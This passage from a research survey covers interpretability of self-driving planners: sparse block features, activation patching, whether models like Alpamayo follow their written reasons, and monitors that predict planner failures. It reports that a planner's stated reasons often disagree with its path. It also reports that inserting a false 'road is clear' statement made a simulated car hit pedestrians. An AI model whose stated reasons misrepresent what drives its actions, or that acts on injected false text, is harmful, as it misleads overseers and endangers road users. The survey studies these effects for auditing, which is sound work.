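to the activation. The four strengths can vary freely, so one block can represent a car facing any way. The Cognitive Revolution describes an example from Goodfire in which the activations for a walking wolf move around within one block as the animal moves. The block seems to contain the animal, its parts and its position in space. The many GTRS features for a car ahead might similarly be fragments of one larger feature, although nobody has tested this.

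Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to three driving world models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. These models learned to predict how a driving scene will develop, and they also plan a path. The researchers took activations from three layers of each model, at the visual tokens the model uses for planning, so each activation vector belongs to one part of the image. SimWAM, for example, has 252 of these tokens in a grid of 12 rows and 21 columns.

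Their own method has 1,024 blocks of four directions and uses 64 blocks for each token. A block that is active at one token can contribute to neighbouring tokens, because roads and nearby vehicles usually cover several tokens. After a first attempt at reconstructing the activations, the method uses the remaining error to correct the strengths and choose the blocks again.

The table compares this method with three others that Tao and colleagues trained on the same 68,538 scenes. The Matryoshka autoencoder learns several nested dictionaries, so its first features alone give a rough reconstruction. The third column shows the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction preserves. The last column shows the average score for locating four kinds of thing in the image with a single feature or block.

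| Method | Numbers per token | Variation preserved | Locating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k autoencoder | 64 | 0.680 | 0.238 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 64 | 0.668 | 0.337 |
| Ordinary blocks | 256 | 0.751 | 0.329 |
| Blocks that reach neighbouring tokens | 256 | 0.755 | 0.348 |

Blocks reconstruct the activations better, but they can use four times as many numbers. The Matryoshka autoencoder was slightly better than ordinary blocks at locating things, even though each of its features has only one direction. Blocks compare more favorably for cars alone. In SimWAM's middle layer, the four block methods averaged 0.388 and the three single-direction methods averaged 0.271. This is some evidence that blocks suit vehicles, but the extra numbers may account for part of the difference.

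### Locating roads and vehicles with a single block

To score the blocks, Tao and colleagues built a scene graph for each of 300 front-camera frames from 50 drives in Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. A scene graph lists the things in a scene and the relations between them, such as which lane a car is in or which of two cars is ahead. Software generated the graphs from maps and object detectors, so they contain some errors. The graphs don't include pedestrians, so the benchmark can't show whether the models have a block for them.

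For each target, the researchers used 232 frames to find the block that best matched the target's location and to choose a threshold. They then tested the block on 66 frames from other drives, which makes this a real test of whether a description predicts where a block is active. The score is F1, calculated from the overlap between the area where the block is active and the area the target covers. These are the results for the version of their method that they trained on a smaller set of 800 scenes, averaged over all nine layers:

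| Target | F1 | Test frames containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 0.65 | 65 |
| Cars | 0.32 | 57 |
| Trucks and buses | 0.23 | 36 |
| Traffic lights | 0.05 | 10 |

The average over the four targets is 0.31, but 0.20 without the road. With the larger training set, the road scored 0.67 and the other three targets averaged 0.24. The road is the easiest target because it fills much of the lower part of nearly every front-camera image, so even a block that was always active there would score fairly well.

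The low score for traffic lights is partly due to the size of the tokens. If SimWAM's grid covers an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each cell is about 90 pixels wide and high. Suppose a traffic light covers 20 by 50 pixels, or 1,000 of the 8,100 in its cell. A block that picked out exactly the right cell would still have an F1 of only

2 × 1,000 / (8,100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.22

The blocks fell well short of that, but the models may still represent traffic lights despite the score of 0.05. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues reconstructed the activations from all the active blocks together and trained linear probes on the region around each object. The probes distinguished red from green lights with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That test used only 17 lights, so the figure is very uncertain.

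The probes did better with vehicles. They judged which of two cars was farther to the left with 95 per cent accuracy, which was farther ahead with 84 per cent, and whether a car was moving with 80 per cent. SimWAM receives only one image, yet the block methods averaged 84 per cent on the movement question in its middle layer, so the probes may have relied on context, such as whether a car was beside the kerb, instead of motion. Still, the collection of blocks contains much more about vehicles than any single block does.

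### Editing blocks to prevent simulated crashes

Tao and colleagues also tested whether changing a block could prevent a collision. They chose 16 cases in which SimWAM or a second model, DriveLaW-Act, planned a path that would hit another vehicle in NAVSIM. They used the scene graphs to shortlist blocks that located cars or roads well, then searched for an edit that avoided the crash.

In the first of the researchers' two main examples, SimWAM was about to hit a box truck. They changed block 460 in layer 15, which was better than any other block in that layer at locating cars and tended to respond to their rear ends. Adding a direction from within the block made the car reach the truck's position about half a second later and avoid it. In the second example, they removed block 952 in layer 7, which was third best at locating the road. This slowed the car and moved its path sideways by up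 to 0.3 metres, and it avoided a delivery truck. Both edits also worked in two more runs with different random noise.

The edits were very large. The researchers measured their size as

ρ = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

where x is the original activation across the whole image and x′ is the edited one. The value was 10.34 for the box truck, so the change was more than ten times the size of the activation itself. For the delivery truck it was 2.54, even though the edit only removed a block that was already there. This is possible because the contributions of different blocks partly cancel out, and removing one leaves the others unbalanced. Both edits may have put the model into a state that no real scene would produce, which makes it hard to say what the blocks do in normal driving.

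In one of several controls, Tao and colleagues tried three random directions from block 460, and none prevented the crash with the box truck, so the size of the successful edit alone doesn't explain why it worked. But they had found the successful direction by calculating, in a different scene, which change within the block would slow the car down without moving it sideways. The result shows that block 460 contains a direction that slows the car, but not that SimWAM slows down when it represents a car ahead more strongly.

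The edit also worked when the researchers applied it outside the part of the image that contained the truck. It therefore seems more like a general signal to slow down than a correction to SimWAM's representation of that particular truck, which one would expect to depend on where they applied it. Removing block 952 only around the truck did not prevent the crash, and neither did removing it everywhere else. One of three random rotations of the block also prevented the crash.

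Some evidence links the two blocks to a property of the whole scene. In 122 other scenes, Tao and colleagues measured how much of the car's lane was free of vehicles in the image. Block 952 was more active when the lane was clearer, with a correlation of 0.64, and block 460 was less active, with a correlation of −0.69. After they adjusted for differences between drives and for how much of the image the road and vehicles covered, the correlations fell to 0.45 and −0.30. Both blocks could therefore help the model estimate how much room the car has, which would be a feature humans can read even though it doesn't represent any one vehicle.

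The chosen edits prevented the collision in 15 of the 16 cases, but only 11 worked in all three runs. Only six also consistently passed the other driving checks, such as staying on the road and keeping a comfortable speed. The researchers took all the cases from scenes they had trained the blocks on, and picked each edit after trying many. It is unknown how often the same edits would help or cause harm in new scenes.

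### One feature can stand for several cars

The three studies split different kinds of vector, which affects whether they could have found a separate feature for each road user.

| Study | Vector | Dictionary | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motzkus and Bernhard | One per candidate path | 256 features | 64 |
| Gagvani and colleagues | One per scene | 384 features | 24 |
| Tao and colleagues | One per part of the image | 1,024 blocks | 64 |

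In SMTS, a feature has only one value for the whole scene. If there are two cars ahead, a "car ahead" feature may become stronger, but it can't be active twice. To distinguish the cars, SMTS would need different features for the nearest car and the second nearest. GTRS has the same limitation for each candidate path. Vectors like these are unlikely to contain one unit per object, even if the planners separated the cars at an earlier stage. These results are therefore good evidence about what reaches the final decision, but they provide little evidence about how the planners represent the scene before that.

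The tokens that Tao and colleagues studied could more easily represent individual objects, because the same block can be active in two places, once for each car. But their benchmark combines all the cars in a frame into a single region before scoring a block, so even a perfect score would show only that the model has a feature for cars in general, not that it distinguishes one car from another. A researcher could test whether it does by checking whether a block's four strengths are similar across one car's tokens and different for the car beside it.

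Most features in these studies remain unnamed. In SMTS, 161 of the 384 features belong to the four clusters, and the names describe the clusters, not the individual features. Of the other 223, 97 were active often enough to analyse but didn't fit into any cluster. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report how many of their 256 features they could name. In the world models, the test for locating things picks out at most four of the 1,024 blocks in each layer.

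## Moving an object's representation from one scene to another

The most direct test of whether a planner represents objects separately would be to copy its activations for one car into a scene without that car, and see whether the planner then drives as if that car were there. Researchers have done parts of this experiment with models that describe images and models that control robot arms, but nobody seems to have published it for a driving planner.

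### Copying a car onto an empty road

Researchers call the technique activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activations from the first. The researcher then runs the model on the second sentence again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation contained information that the model uses to choose the city.

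For a driving planner, suppose scene A has a stopped car ahead and the planned distance is 8 metres. Scene B shows the same road without the car, and the planned distance is 24 metres. A researcher runs scene B again and, at one layer, replaces the tokens where the car would be with the corresponding tokens from scene A. The later layers then run as usual. If the plan shortens to 10 metres, the recovered effect is

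(24 − 10) / (24 − 8) = 0.875

A value of 0 means the patch didn't change the planned distance, and 1 means the patch shortened it as much as the real car did.

The result depends on the layer at which the tokens are copied. Copying the car's tokens before the first layer is much like pasting the car into the image, so any planner that brakes for cars should score close to 1. By the last layers, the copied tokens may contain little more than a signal to stop. The middle layers are the most informative because the planner has processed the image by then but may not yet have chosen a path.

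### What each hypothesis predicts

A recovered effect of 0.875 doesn't show that the planner represents the car as an object, because the copied tokens could instead contain a general signal to slow down, like the one Tao and colleagues seem to have found in SimWAM.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out a way to test hypotheses about how a network works. Researchers first write a simple program that might describe the network. For a driving planner, the program could keep a list of road users, each with a lane and a distance, and stop the car behind the nearest one in its path. The researchers then carry out an interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running a model on one input while setting some internal variables to the values they would have for another input.

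Researchers make the same swap in the program and in the network, and compare the results. When they copy the stopped car from scene A into the program's list for scene B, the program's plan shortens to 8 metres. The network's plan after the swap is 10 metres, which is close, but the researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as a match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how well a program describes a network by how accurately the program predicts the network's results over many swaps.

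The hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly when the copied car did not affect the plan in its original scene. Suppose scene C has a stopped car in the left lane, and the planner continues straight for 24 metres. A researcher copies the car's activations into scene B and commands the planner to move left. If the planner now slows down or delays the lane change, the activations must have contained information about the car itself. They are unlikely to have contained a general signal to slow down, because the planner had no reason to slow down in scene C.

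A researcher could also copy the activations for the car ahead in scene A into the tokens for the left lane of scene B, though the result would be harder to interpret. If the planner infers a car's location from which tokens represent it, the plan for going straight should stay close to 24 metres. But the copied activations may also contain the car's original location, in which case the planner might still brake as if the car were in its own lane. A general signal to slow down would have the same effect, so the researcher could not tell the two apart from the braking alone.

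Copying two objects into a scene tests whether the planner combines them correctly. Suppose the car plans to travel 24 metres in scene B, but a van pulling out would limit the plan to 12 metres and a cyclist pulling out would limit it to 9. If the planner represents them separately, copying both into scene B should give 9 metres, since the car has to stop for whichever comes first. If each one adds to a shared signal to slow down, the van takes 12 metres off the plan and the cyclist takes off 15, so the car doesn't move at all. A shared signal that levels off could also give about 9 metres, so this test provides weaker evidence than the lane-change test.

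Researchers can also copy one property and leave the rest of the object as it is. They first have to find the directions in the activations that encode the property, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) develops a method for properties that are spread over many numbers. The new activation is

h′ = h_B + P(h_A − h_B)

where h_A and h_B are the activations for the object in the two scenes, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Suppose a junction has one green light for going straight and another for turning left. Copying only the colour red to the left-turn light should stop a planner that is about to turn left but not one that is going straight. Likewise, increasing only the distance to a stopped car by 5 metres should lengthen the plan by about 5 metres.

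| Patch | Separate objects | One signal to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, planner going straight | Shorter plan | Shorter plan |
| Car from the left lane, planner told to move left | Slower or later lane change | Little change |
| Van and cyclist together | 9 m | 0 m if the effects add up |
| Red copied to the left-turn light, planner going straight | Little change | Shorter plan |

Copying a single property also tests whether people can read the representation, because the researchers have to name the property and predict its effect. If they could only copy a car as a whole, the planner's representation would be object-like but still largely unreadable.

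### Controls

The simplest control is to copy the same number of tokens from an empty stretch of road. If this also shortens the plan, the car's tokens may shorten it for reasons largely unrelated to the car.

Random patches of equal size show how much a planner reacts to any disturbance. In a language model described in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patches in the early layers repaired 73.1 per cent of failed answers, but random patches also repaired 20.5 per cent. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) leaves one model out of its conclusions because patching seemed to restore the full effect at every layer. The control recovered an even larger effect, 1.38.

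Planners that start from random noise, such as Alpamayo 1, need the same noise in the patched and unpatched runs. In three scenes tested in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026), changing only the noise moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 3.23 metres on average, while the change under study moved it by 0.107 metres. Averaging over n independent runs reduces this variation by a factor of about √n, so without matched noise the study would have needed roughly 900 runs to bring the variation down to the size of the effect. Even with matched noise, a patch may work with one noise pattern and fail with another, so researchers should repeat each comparison with several seeds.

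Researchers also need to test several layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the main processing for locating objects happens in the early to middle layers of one model, LLaVA, and in the middle to late layers of another, InternVL. A layer that works for one planner may therefore not work for another.

### How a patch can mislead

By the middle layers, attention may have spread information about the car to other tokens, such as those for the road in front of it. If a researcher copies only the car's own tokens into scene B, the surrounding tokens still contain information about a clear road, so the plan may hardly change. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar effect in vision-language models, where replacing only the last token left 90 to 98 per cent of answers unchanged, while replacing all the tokens changed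 60 to 84 per cent. A researcher can start by replacing every token in the planner and then narrow the set. If the plan changes only when the set includes tokens from all over the image, the planner probably doesn't keep the car's information in a separate place at that layer.

Later layers can also compensate for a patch, much as the effect of removing an object faded at Alpamayo 1's last token. The trajectory expert draws on every layer of the language model, but a patch at layer 20 can't change the keys and values from the first 19, so the expert still receives information about a clear road. To avoid this, researchers could replace the keys and values at the car's positions in all 36 layers.

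Copying only some directions in an activation can produce an effect that never occurs in normal driving. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when a car is ahead and 0 otherwise, but the later layers ignore it. The second would make the planner brake, but it is always 0 in normal driving. If scene A has a car ahead and scene B does not, the activation is (1, 0) in scene A and (0, 0) in scene B.

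A researcher looking for a direction that makes the planner brake might choose one that increases both numbers equally. Copying the part of scene A's activation that lies along this direction changes scene B's activation to (0.5, 0.5). The planner brakes because the second number is no longer 0, which activates a dormant path. The researcher wrongly concludes that the planner normally uses this direction to respond to cars. Copying scene A's whole activation would give (1, 0) and have no effect, so comparing the two patches can reveal the mistake.

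Even a whole-token patch can create a combination that the planner would never produce, such as a car token beside road tokens that carry no trace of the car's shadow. The planner might then brake because the combination is unusual. Researchers can check whether the patched activations resemble those from ordinary scenes, and whether the planned path resembles the one from a real scene with the car.

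*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results can also vary with the measure researchers choose. A plan might swerve around the copied car and still be 24 metres long, so measuring only its length would give a recovered effect of 0.

### Swapping objects in a vision-language model

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used patching to study how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B tracks coloured shapes. The model received an image of two objects and a sentence describing one of them, and had to describe the other. The researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a run in which the objects had swapped places. Heads in layers 18 to 21 mainly determined the position of the object to describe, and heads in layers 21 to 27 then retrieved its colour from the image.

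The researchers next tried to make the model confuse two objects. For images with four shapes in a grid, they calculated the average difference D between the attention keys at positions A and B. They then changed the keys to

K_A′ = K_A + D and K_B′ = K_B − D

and asked for the colour of the shape at A. When they made this change in layers 21 to 28, the swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective at making the model retrieve the colour of the shape at B. It was much less effective in the layers before 21.

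The model therefore uses position as a kind of label that links an object's properties, which is evidence of binding. The label worked less well when many objects shared colours and shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79 per cent when the objects were distinct and 59 per cent when they were similar. For the similar objects, the researchers replaced the last token's activation at layer 18 with the average from the easier images that had the same target position. This raised accuracy to 70 per cent, recovering about half of the loss.

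If a driving planner uses similar labels, a car copied into another lane might keep the label for its old position, so researchers would have to change the label too. But Assouel and colleagues tested just one model, on simple shapes against a plain background, so their result is only a reason to look for such labels in planners.

### Swapping objects in front of a robot

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) comes closest to the two-scene experiment. It covers three vision-language-action models that control robot arms (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot). Each scene contained two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and a second version swapped their positions. The researchers measured how far each patch moved the arm's planned path towards the other object, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the full distance. They repeated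 each patch with eight noise seeds.

Researchers could separate information about where the objects are, which one to pick up and where to reach by changing the layout, the instruction or both. Suppose the first scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In the second scene, the banana is on the left and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the arm reaches left in both. If a patch from the second scene to the first transfers only where to reach, the arm still reaches left, but if it transfers the choice of object, the arm reaches right for the banana.

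Patching the early image tokens transferred the layout, and patching the early token for the object's name transferred the choice of object. Later text tokens contained the place to reach. The part of each model that generates movements, which is similar to Alpamayo 1's trajectory expert, relied mostly on one to three layers of the language model. In MolmoBot, patching only this part's connection to layer 24 moved the path more than halfway to the other object. But when the place to reach was the same in both scenes, no patch to these connections moved the path by more than 2.2 per cent of that distance.

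The movement generator thus seems to receive a location to reach, without separate information about the objects. A driving planner could similarly represent individual road users in its earlier layers but pass only a stopping point to its trajectory expert. A researcher who patched only the trajectory expert would then miss those representations. The robot experiment doesn't show that the models represent the apple separately, though, because the image patches replaced a camera's whole view. It also used only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the first moment of each task.

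Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced activations throughout a task instead of at one moment. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them into its movement generator while it faced another scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the movements from the first task. For two of the other models, the rate was 52.1 per cent (SmolVLA) and 57.0 per cent (GR00T N1.5).

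On a real arm, inserting the recorded activations made π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one task and 18 of 26 for another. Equally large random changes to the activations did so in one of 48 trials. Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with the inserted activations, whereas without them it went to the object.

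They conclude that the model ties its movements to fixed coordinates instead of to the object. But they replaced activations in the last two of the movement generator's 18 layers, where the movement may already be almost complete. If so, replaying activations there is close to replaying the movement. The unaltered model did find the object in its new position, so it must have used the object's current location somewhere before those layers.

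Other robot studies steer features without copying them between scenes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies internal directions that correspond to how fast and which way a robot moves, and that affect its actions. Swann and colleagues (2026), whose work Grant and colleagues summarise, used features from a sparse autoencoder to influence which object π0.5 picked up without an instruction. This suggests that the model has features linked to particular objects, but a feature for cups could stand for every cup on the table rather than one particular cup.

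### How close driving research has come

*Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) describes a driving model that compresses a path into tokens and reconstructs it using information about the surroundings. When researchers copied the tokens from one scene to another, the model produced a similar manoeuvre that fitted the new road. Where the road didn't allow the car to go straight, the model produced a valid alternative. The tokens encode what the planner's own car does, so copying them transfers its manoeuvre, not the representation of another road user.

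Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen changed how strongly Alpamayo-R1 attends to a particular vehicle. In 50 computer-generated lane-change scenes, they located the vehicle ahead with an object detector and found the image tokens that covered it. They then raised those tokens' attention scores by up to 4, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by as much as e⁴, or about 55. Applying the maximum increase in the last eight layers moved the planned path by 17 centimetres on average, usually towards the side the vehicle was on.

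In a smaller test with five scenes, the same change moved the path by 2.0 centimetres when applied in the first eight layers and by 67.6 centimetres when applied in all 36. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues didn't apply it to an equal number of background tokens or to a second vehicle. They point out that, without these controls, the results show that the path responds to changes in attention but not that it responds to that particular vehicle.

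Panda and colleagues list activation patching among their tools for analyzing Alpamayo 1, but they report only comparisons between activations for original and edited images. Jeon and colleagues came closer to moving an object's representation between scenes by editing predicted vehicle positions, but their models take a list of vehicles as input.

PlanT 2.0, whose input is also a list, would be a good model to test first. A researcher could copy one car's token into another scene after several layers of attention and check whether the plan changes as much as it does when the car is in that scene's input from the start. If the plan changes less, attention has probably spread the car's information to other tokens.

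SMTS is a convenient camera-based planner for this experiment because its four decoder blocks, as Gagvani and colleagues describe them, leave the image tokens unchanged. A researcher could copy a car's image tokens once, before the first block, and all four blocks would use the copies. Once the information is in SMTS's single scene vector, however, no set of positions belongs to the car. The researcher would have to copy the vector's components along particular directions instead, which risks activating a dormant path that the model does not normally use.

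In Alpamayo 1, a stopped car ahead would normally appear in all four frames from each of the two forward-facing cameras, so a researcher moving the car to another scene would have to copy its tokens in all eight images. If the researcher copied them in only one, the planner would still have seven images of a clear road.

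## What the answer means for explaining and auditing driving systems

It will remain uncertain whether camera-based planners have separate internal units for road users until someone copies a road user's representation from one scene to another in such a planner. Investigators and regulators can't wait for that experiment, but some of their questions don't depend on its result.

### Two meanings of "it braked for the cyclist"

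"The car braked for the cyclist" can be a claim about behaviour, meaning that the car would not have braked without the cyclist there. It can also be a claim about mechanism, meaning that something inside the planner represented the cyclist and caused the braking.

Anyone who can run the planner can test the behavioural claim that it braked for the cyclist by removing the cyclist from the camera images and running it again with everything else unchanged. If the planner no longer brakes, the cyclist's presence caused the braking. The test uses only the planner's input and output, so it works both for a planner with object slots and for one that compresses the scene into a single vector. Replacing the cyclist with another object can make the explanation more precise. If the planner brakes just as hard for a wheelie bin in the same place, it probably braked for an obstacle and not for a cyclist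 in particular. The test has the usual problems of removal tests, such as flaws in the edited images.

To test the mechanistic claim, a researcher has to find the part of the activations that represents the cyclist, change only that part and check whether the braking changes. In SparseDrive, the researcher would look first in the cyclist's slot. In SMTS, the single scene vector may contain only a general signal to slow down, in which case no part represents the cyclist. Failing to find such a part wouldn't show that none exists, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

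An explanation can describe a car's behaviour correctly but be wrong about how its planner produced that behaviour. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) modified a planner that receives a list of objects, built by the driverless car company Motional. They replaced its last layer with one that recognises concepts such as "close to cyclist" and another that scores candidate paths using only those concepts, so the concepts do determine which path the planner chooses.

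In road tests, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

At another location, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped in the same place, which was enough to refute the driver's explanation. The concept layer suggested that the planner was treating the scene like training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but it couldn't show why. On recorded drives, the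 layer's average precision was 23 per cent, so most of the concepts it reported were wrong.

### Whether written reasons explain the path

*Alpamayo-R1* lists human-readable explanations and possible safety checks during driving among the benefits of having a model write a reason before it plans a path. These checks require the reason and the path to agree. The reason is a mechanistic explanation only if it also helps cause the path.

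Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, worked out how demanding the causal condition is. They describe an ideal model as a chain:

images → scene description → justification → decision → path

In such a model, changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must make the path turn right, and the images must influence the path only through that decision. The text and path will then always agree, but they can also agree in a model that derives each separately from the images. Alpamayo's trajectory expert can attend directly to the image tokens, so agreement alone can't show that the written reason affected the path.

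Three studies from 2026 used different methods to measure whether a model's path agrees with its stated reason. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged by hand whether Alpamayo 1.5's path carried out the manoeuvre in its written reason. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded rare situations, such as road closures and accidents, and used a text classifier to compare four stated steering and acceleration actions with the path. Manalu and colleagues checked whether paths ended on the left or right when the reason mentioned moving to one side. They also tested AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model.

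| Study | Model | What counted as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Path carries out the stated manoeuvre | 74 of 100 |
| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Path ends on the stated side | 71 of 155 |
| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo-R1 | Path ends on the stated side | 59 of 121 |
| Manalu and colleagues | AutoVLA | Path ends on the stated side | 187 of 202 |
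| Wagner and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | All stated actions match | 15.9% |
| Wagner and colleagues | Alpamayo 2 | All stated actions match | 14.0% |

Much of the difference comes from the measures. In Wagner and colleagues' test, an average of 61 per cent of Alpamayo 1.5's individual actions matched what it wrote. If the four matches were independent, all four would occur in only about 14 per cent of scenes (0.61⁴). The 15.9 per cent rate for all four matching therefore doesn't mean that the model usually does the opposite of what it writes.

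Bends in the road may explain some of the poor results for left and right. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Manalu and colleagues judged the side by the path's lateral endpoint, which can easily obscure a small nudge.

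Yu and colleagues' figure, however, is high partly because they left out bad reasons. They started with 150 outputs and rejected 50, mostly because the text cited something that the scene didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in fact in the next lane. Only 74 of the 150 (49 per cent) had both a sound reason and a matching path. Reasons for following another vehicle were sound in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were sound in only 16 of 42.

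Disagreement between the stated reasons and the path can still serve as a warning. Among the 100 outputs with sound reasons, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match the reasons were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The best automatic monitor, which gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

When the text and the path disagree, the text may describe the better plan. Wagner and colleagues converted each model's stated actions into a path and compared it with the path the model had planned. The path from the stated actions was better in 86 per cent of the decided comparisons for AutoVLA, but in only 46 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38 per cent for Alpamayo 2. Making the Alpamayo models follow their stated actions would have made their plans slightly worse on average.

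### Whether the text influences the path

Researchers test whether a planner's stated reasons influence its path by changing the text and keeping the images the same. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the decision in each reason, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect was 0.64 metres on average over the path and 2.09 metres at its end. They describe the link as weak because blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres on average, about five times as much. But blanking every camera is an extreme change, and the 2.09-metre shift at the end of the path is more than half the width of a typical lane.

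Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons strongly influenced its driving in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced those reasons with text about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasons. In scenes where the car otherwise always stopped, they inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

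CARLA's computer graphics differ from the real footage that Alpamayo was trained on, so the images probably had less influence than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

Wagner and colleagues hid the written reasons from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that produces the path. The average path error fell slightly, from 3.30 to 2.95 metres, but this change is close to the variation between runs. The result doesn't contradict the other two studies, because the text can change individual paths without making them better or worse on average. Alpamayo 1.5's text seems to influence its path, but usually less than the images do.

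A model's text can also agree with its path even when the meaning of the text has no influence on the path. In ORION, another vision-language-action model, the text and the path agreed more often than in Alpamayo. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted one of ORION's own explanations for braking throughout a drive on an empty road, the plan shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. AutoVLA had the highest agreement in Manalu and colleagues' study, but deleting its text moved the path 0.67 metres, while rewriting the decision moved it 0.26 metres.

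Questioning the model doesn't avoid this problem. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks Alpamayo 1.5 about the causes in a scene, including which objects are currently influencing driving decisions, and tests its paths separately. A model that has learned what careful drivers brake for could answer correctly even if its own path depended on something else. It is safer to use a written reason to choose a behavioural test. If the text gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing down, an investigator can remove the cyclist and see whether the plan changes.

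Training can link a model's stated reasons more closely to its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching its reasons and actions improved their consistency by 37 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. But Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models with and without this training and found that paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. A closer link also makes a false reason more likely to cause a crash.

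### Predicting failures with and without internal access

An auditor may want to use a planner's activations to predict failures rather than to explain its behavior. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether access to activations improves these predictions. They trained small networks, called monitors, to predict when the planner VAD would fail on nuScenes. One monitor received VAD's planning vector, 512 numbers that combine information about the car, road users and the map. Another received only 24 numbers from outside the network: nine for the ego state, three for the route command and twelve for the six planned waypoints. A third received all 536 numbers.

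They ran a similar test on LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras. The outside information was the set of lanes the network had drawn, and an average lane error of more than half a metre counted as a failure.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5.

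| Failure | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: average path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path error above 2 m or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to the side of the human path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
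| VAD: touches the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

The internal features predict most failures well, but adding them to the outside information never produced a statistically clear gain. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.0135 (95 per cent interval −0.035 to 0.008). Averaging over five training runs gave a change of +0.006, also within the margin of error, so a small benefit is still possible.

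This is partly unsurprising because the path error is calculated from the planned path, which the outside monitor receives. Advani and colleagues therefore included close passes and contact with the road edge, which depend on the positions of road users or the shape of the road, information that the 24 numbers don't contain. Even for these events, the planning vector gave no clear advantage. Another monitor received VAD's 32 most confident road-user slots and scored 0.697 for close passes, about the same as the monitor with no information about other road users.

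The high scores for heading errors are partly misleading. These errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor given only the route command scored 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of the errors occur, all the monitors performed close to chance.

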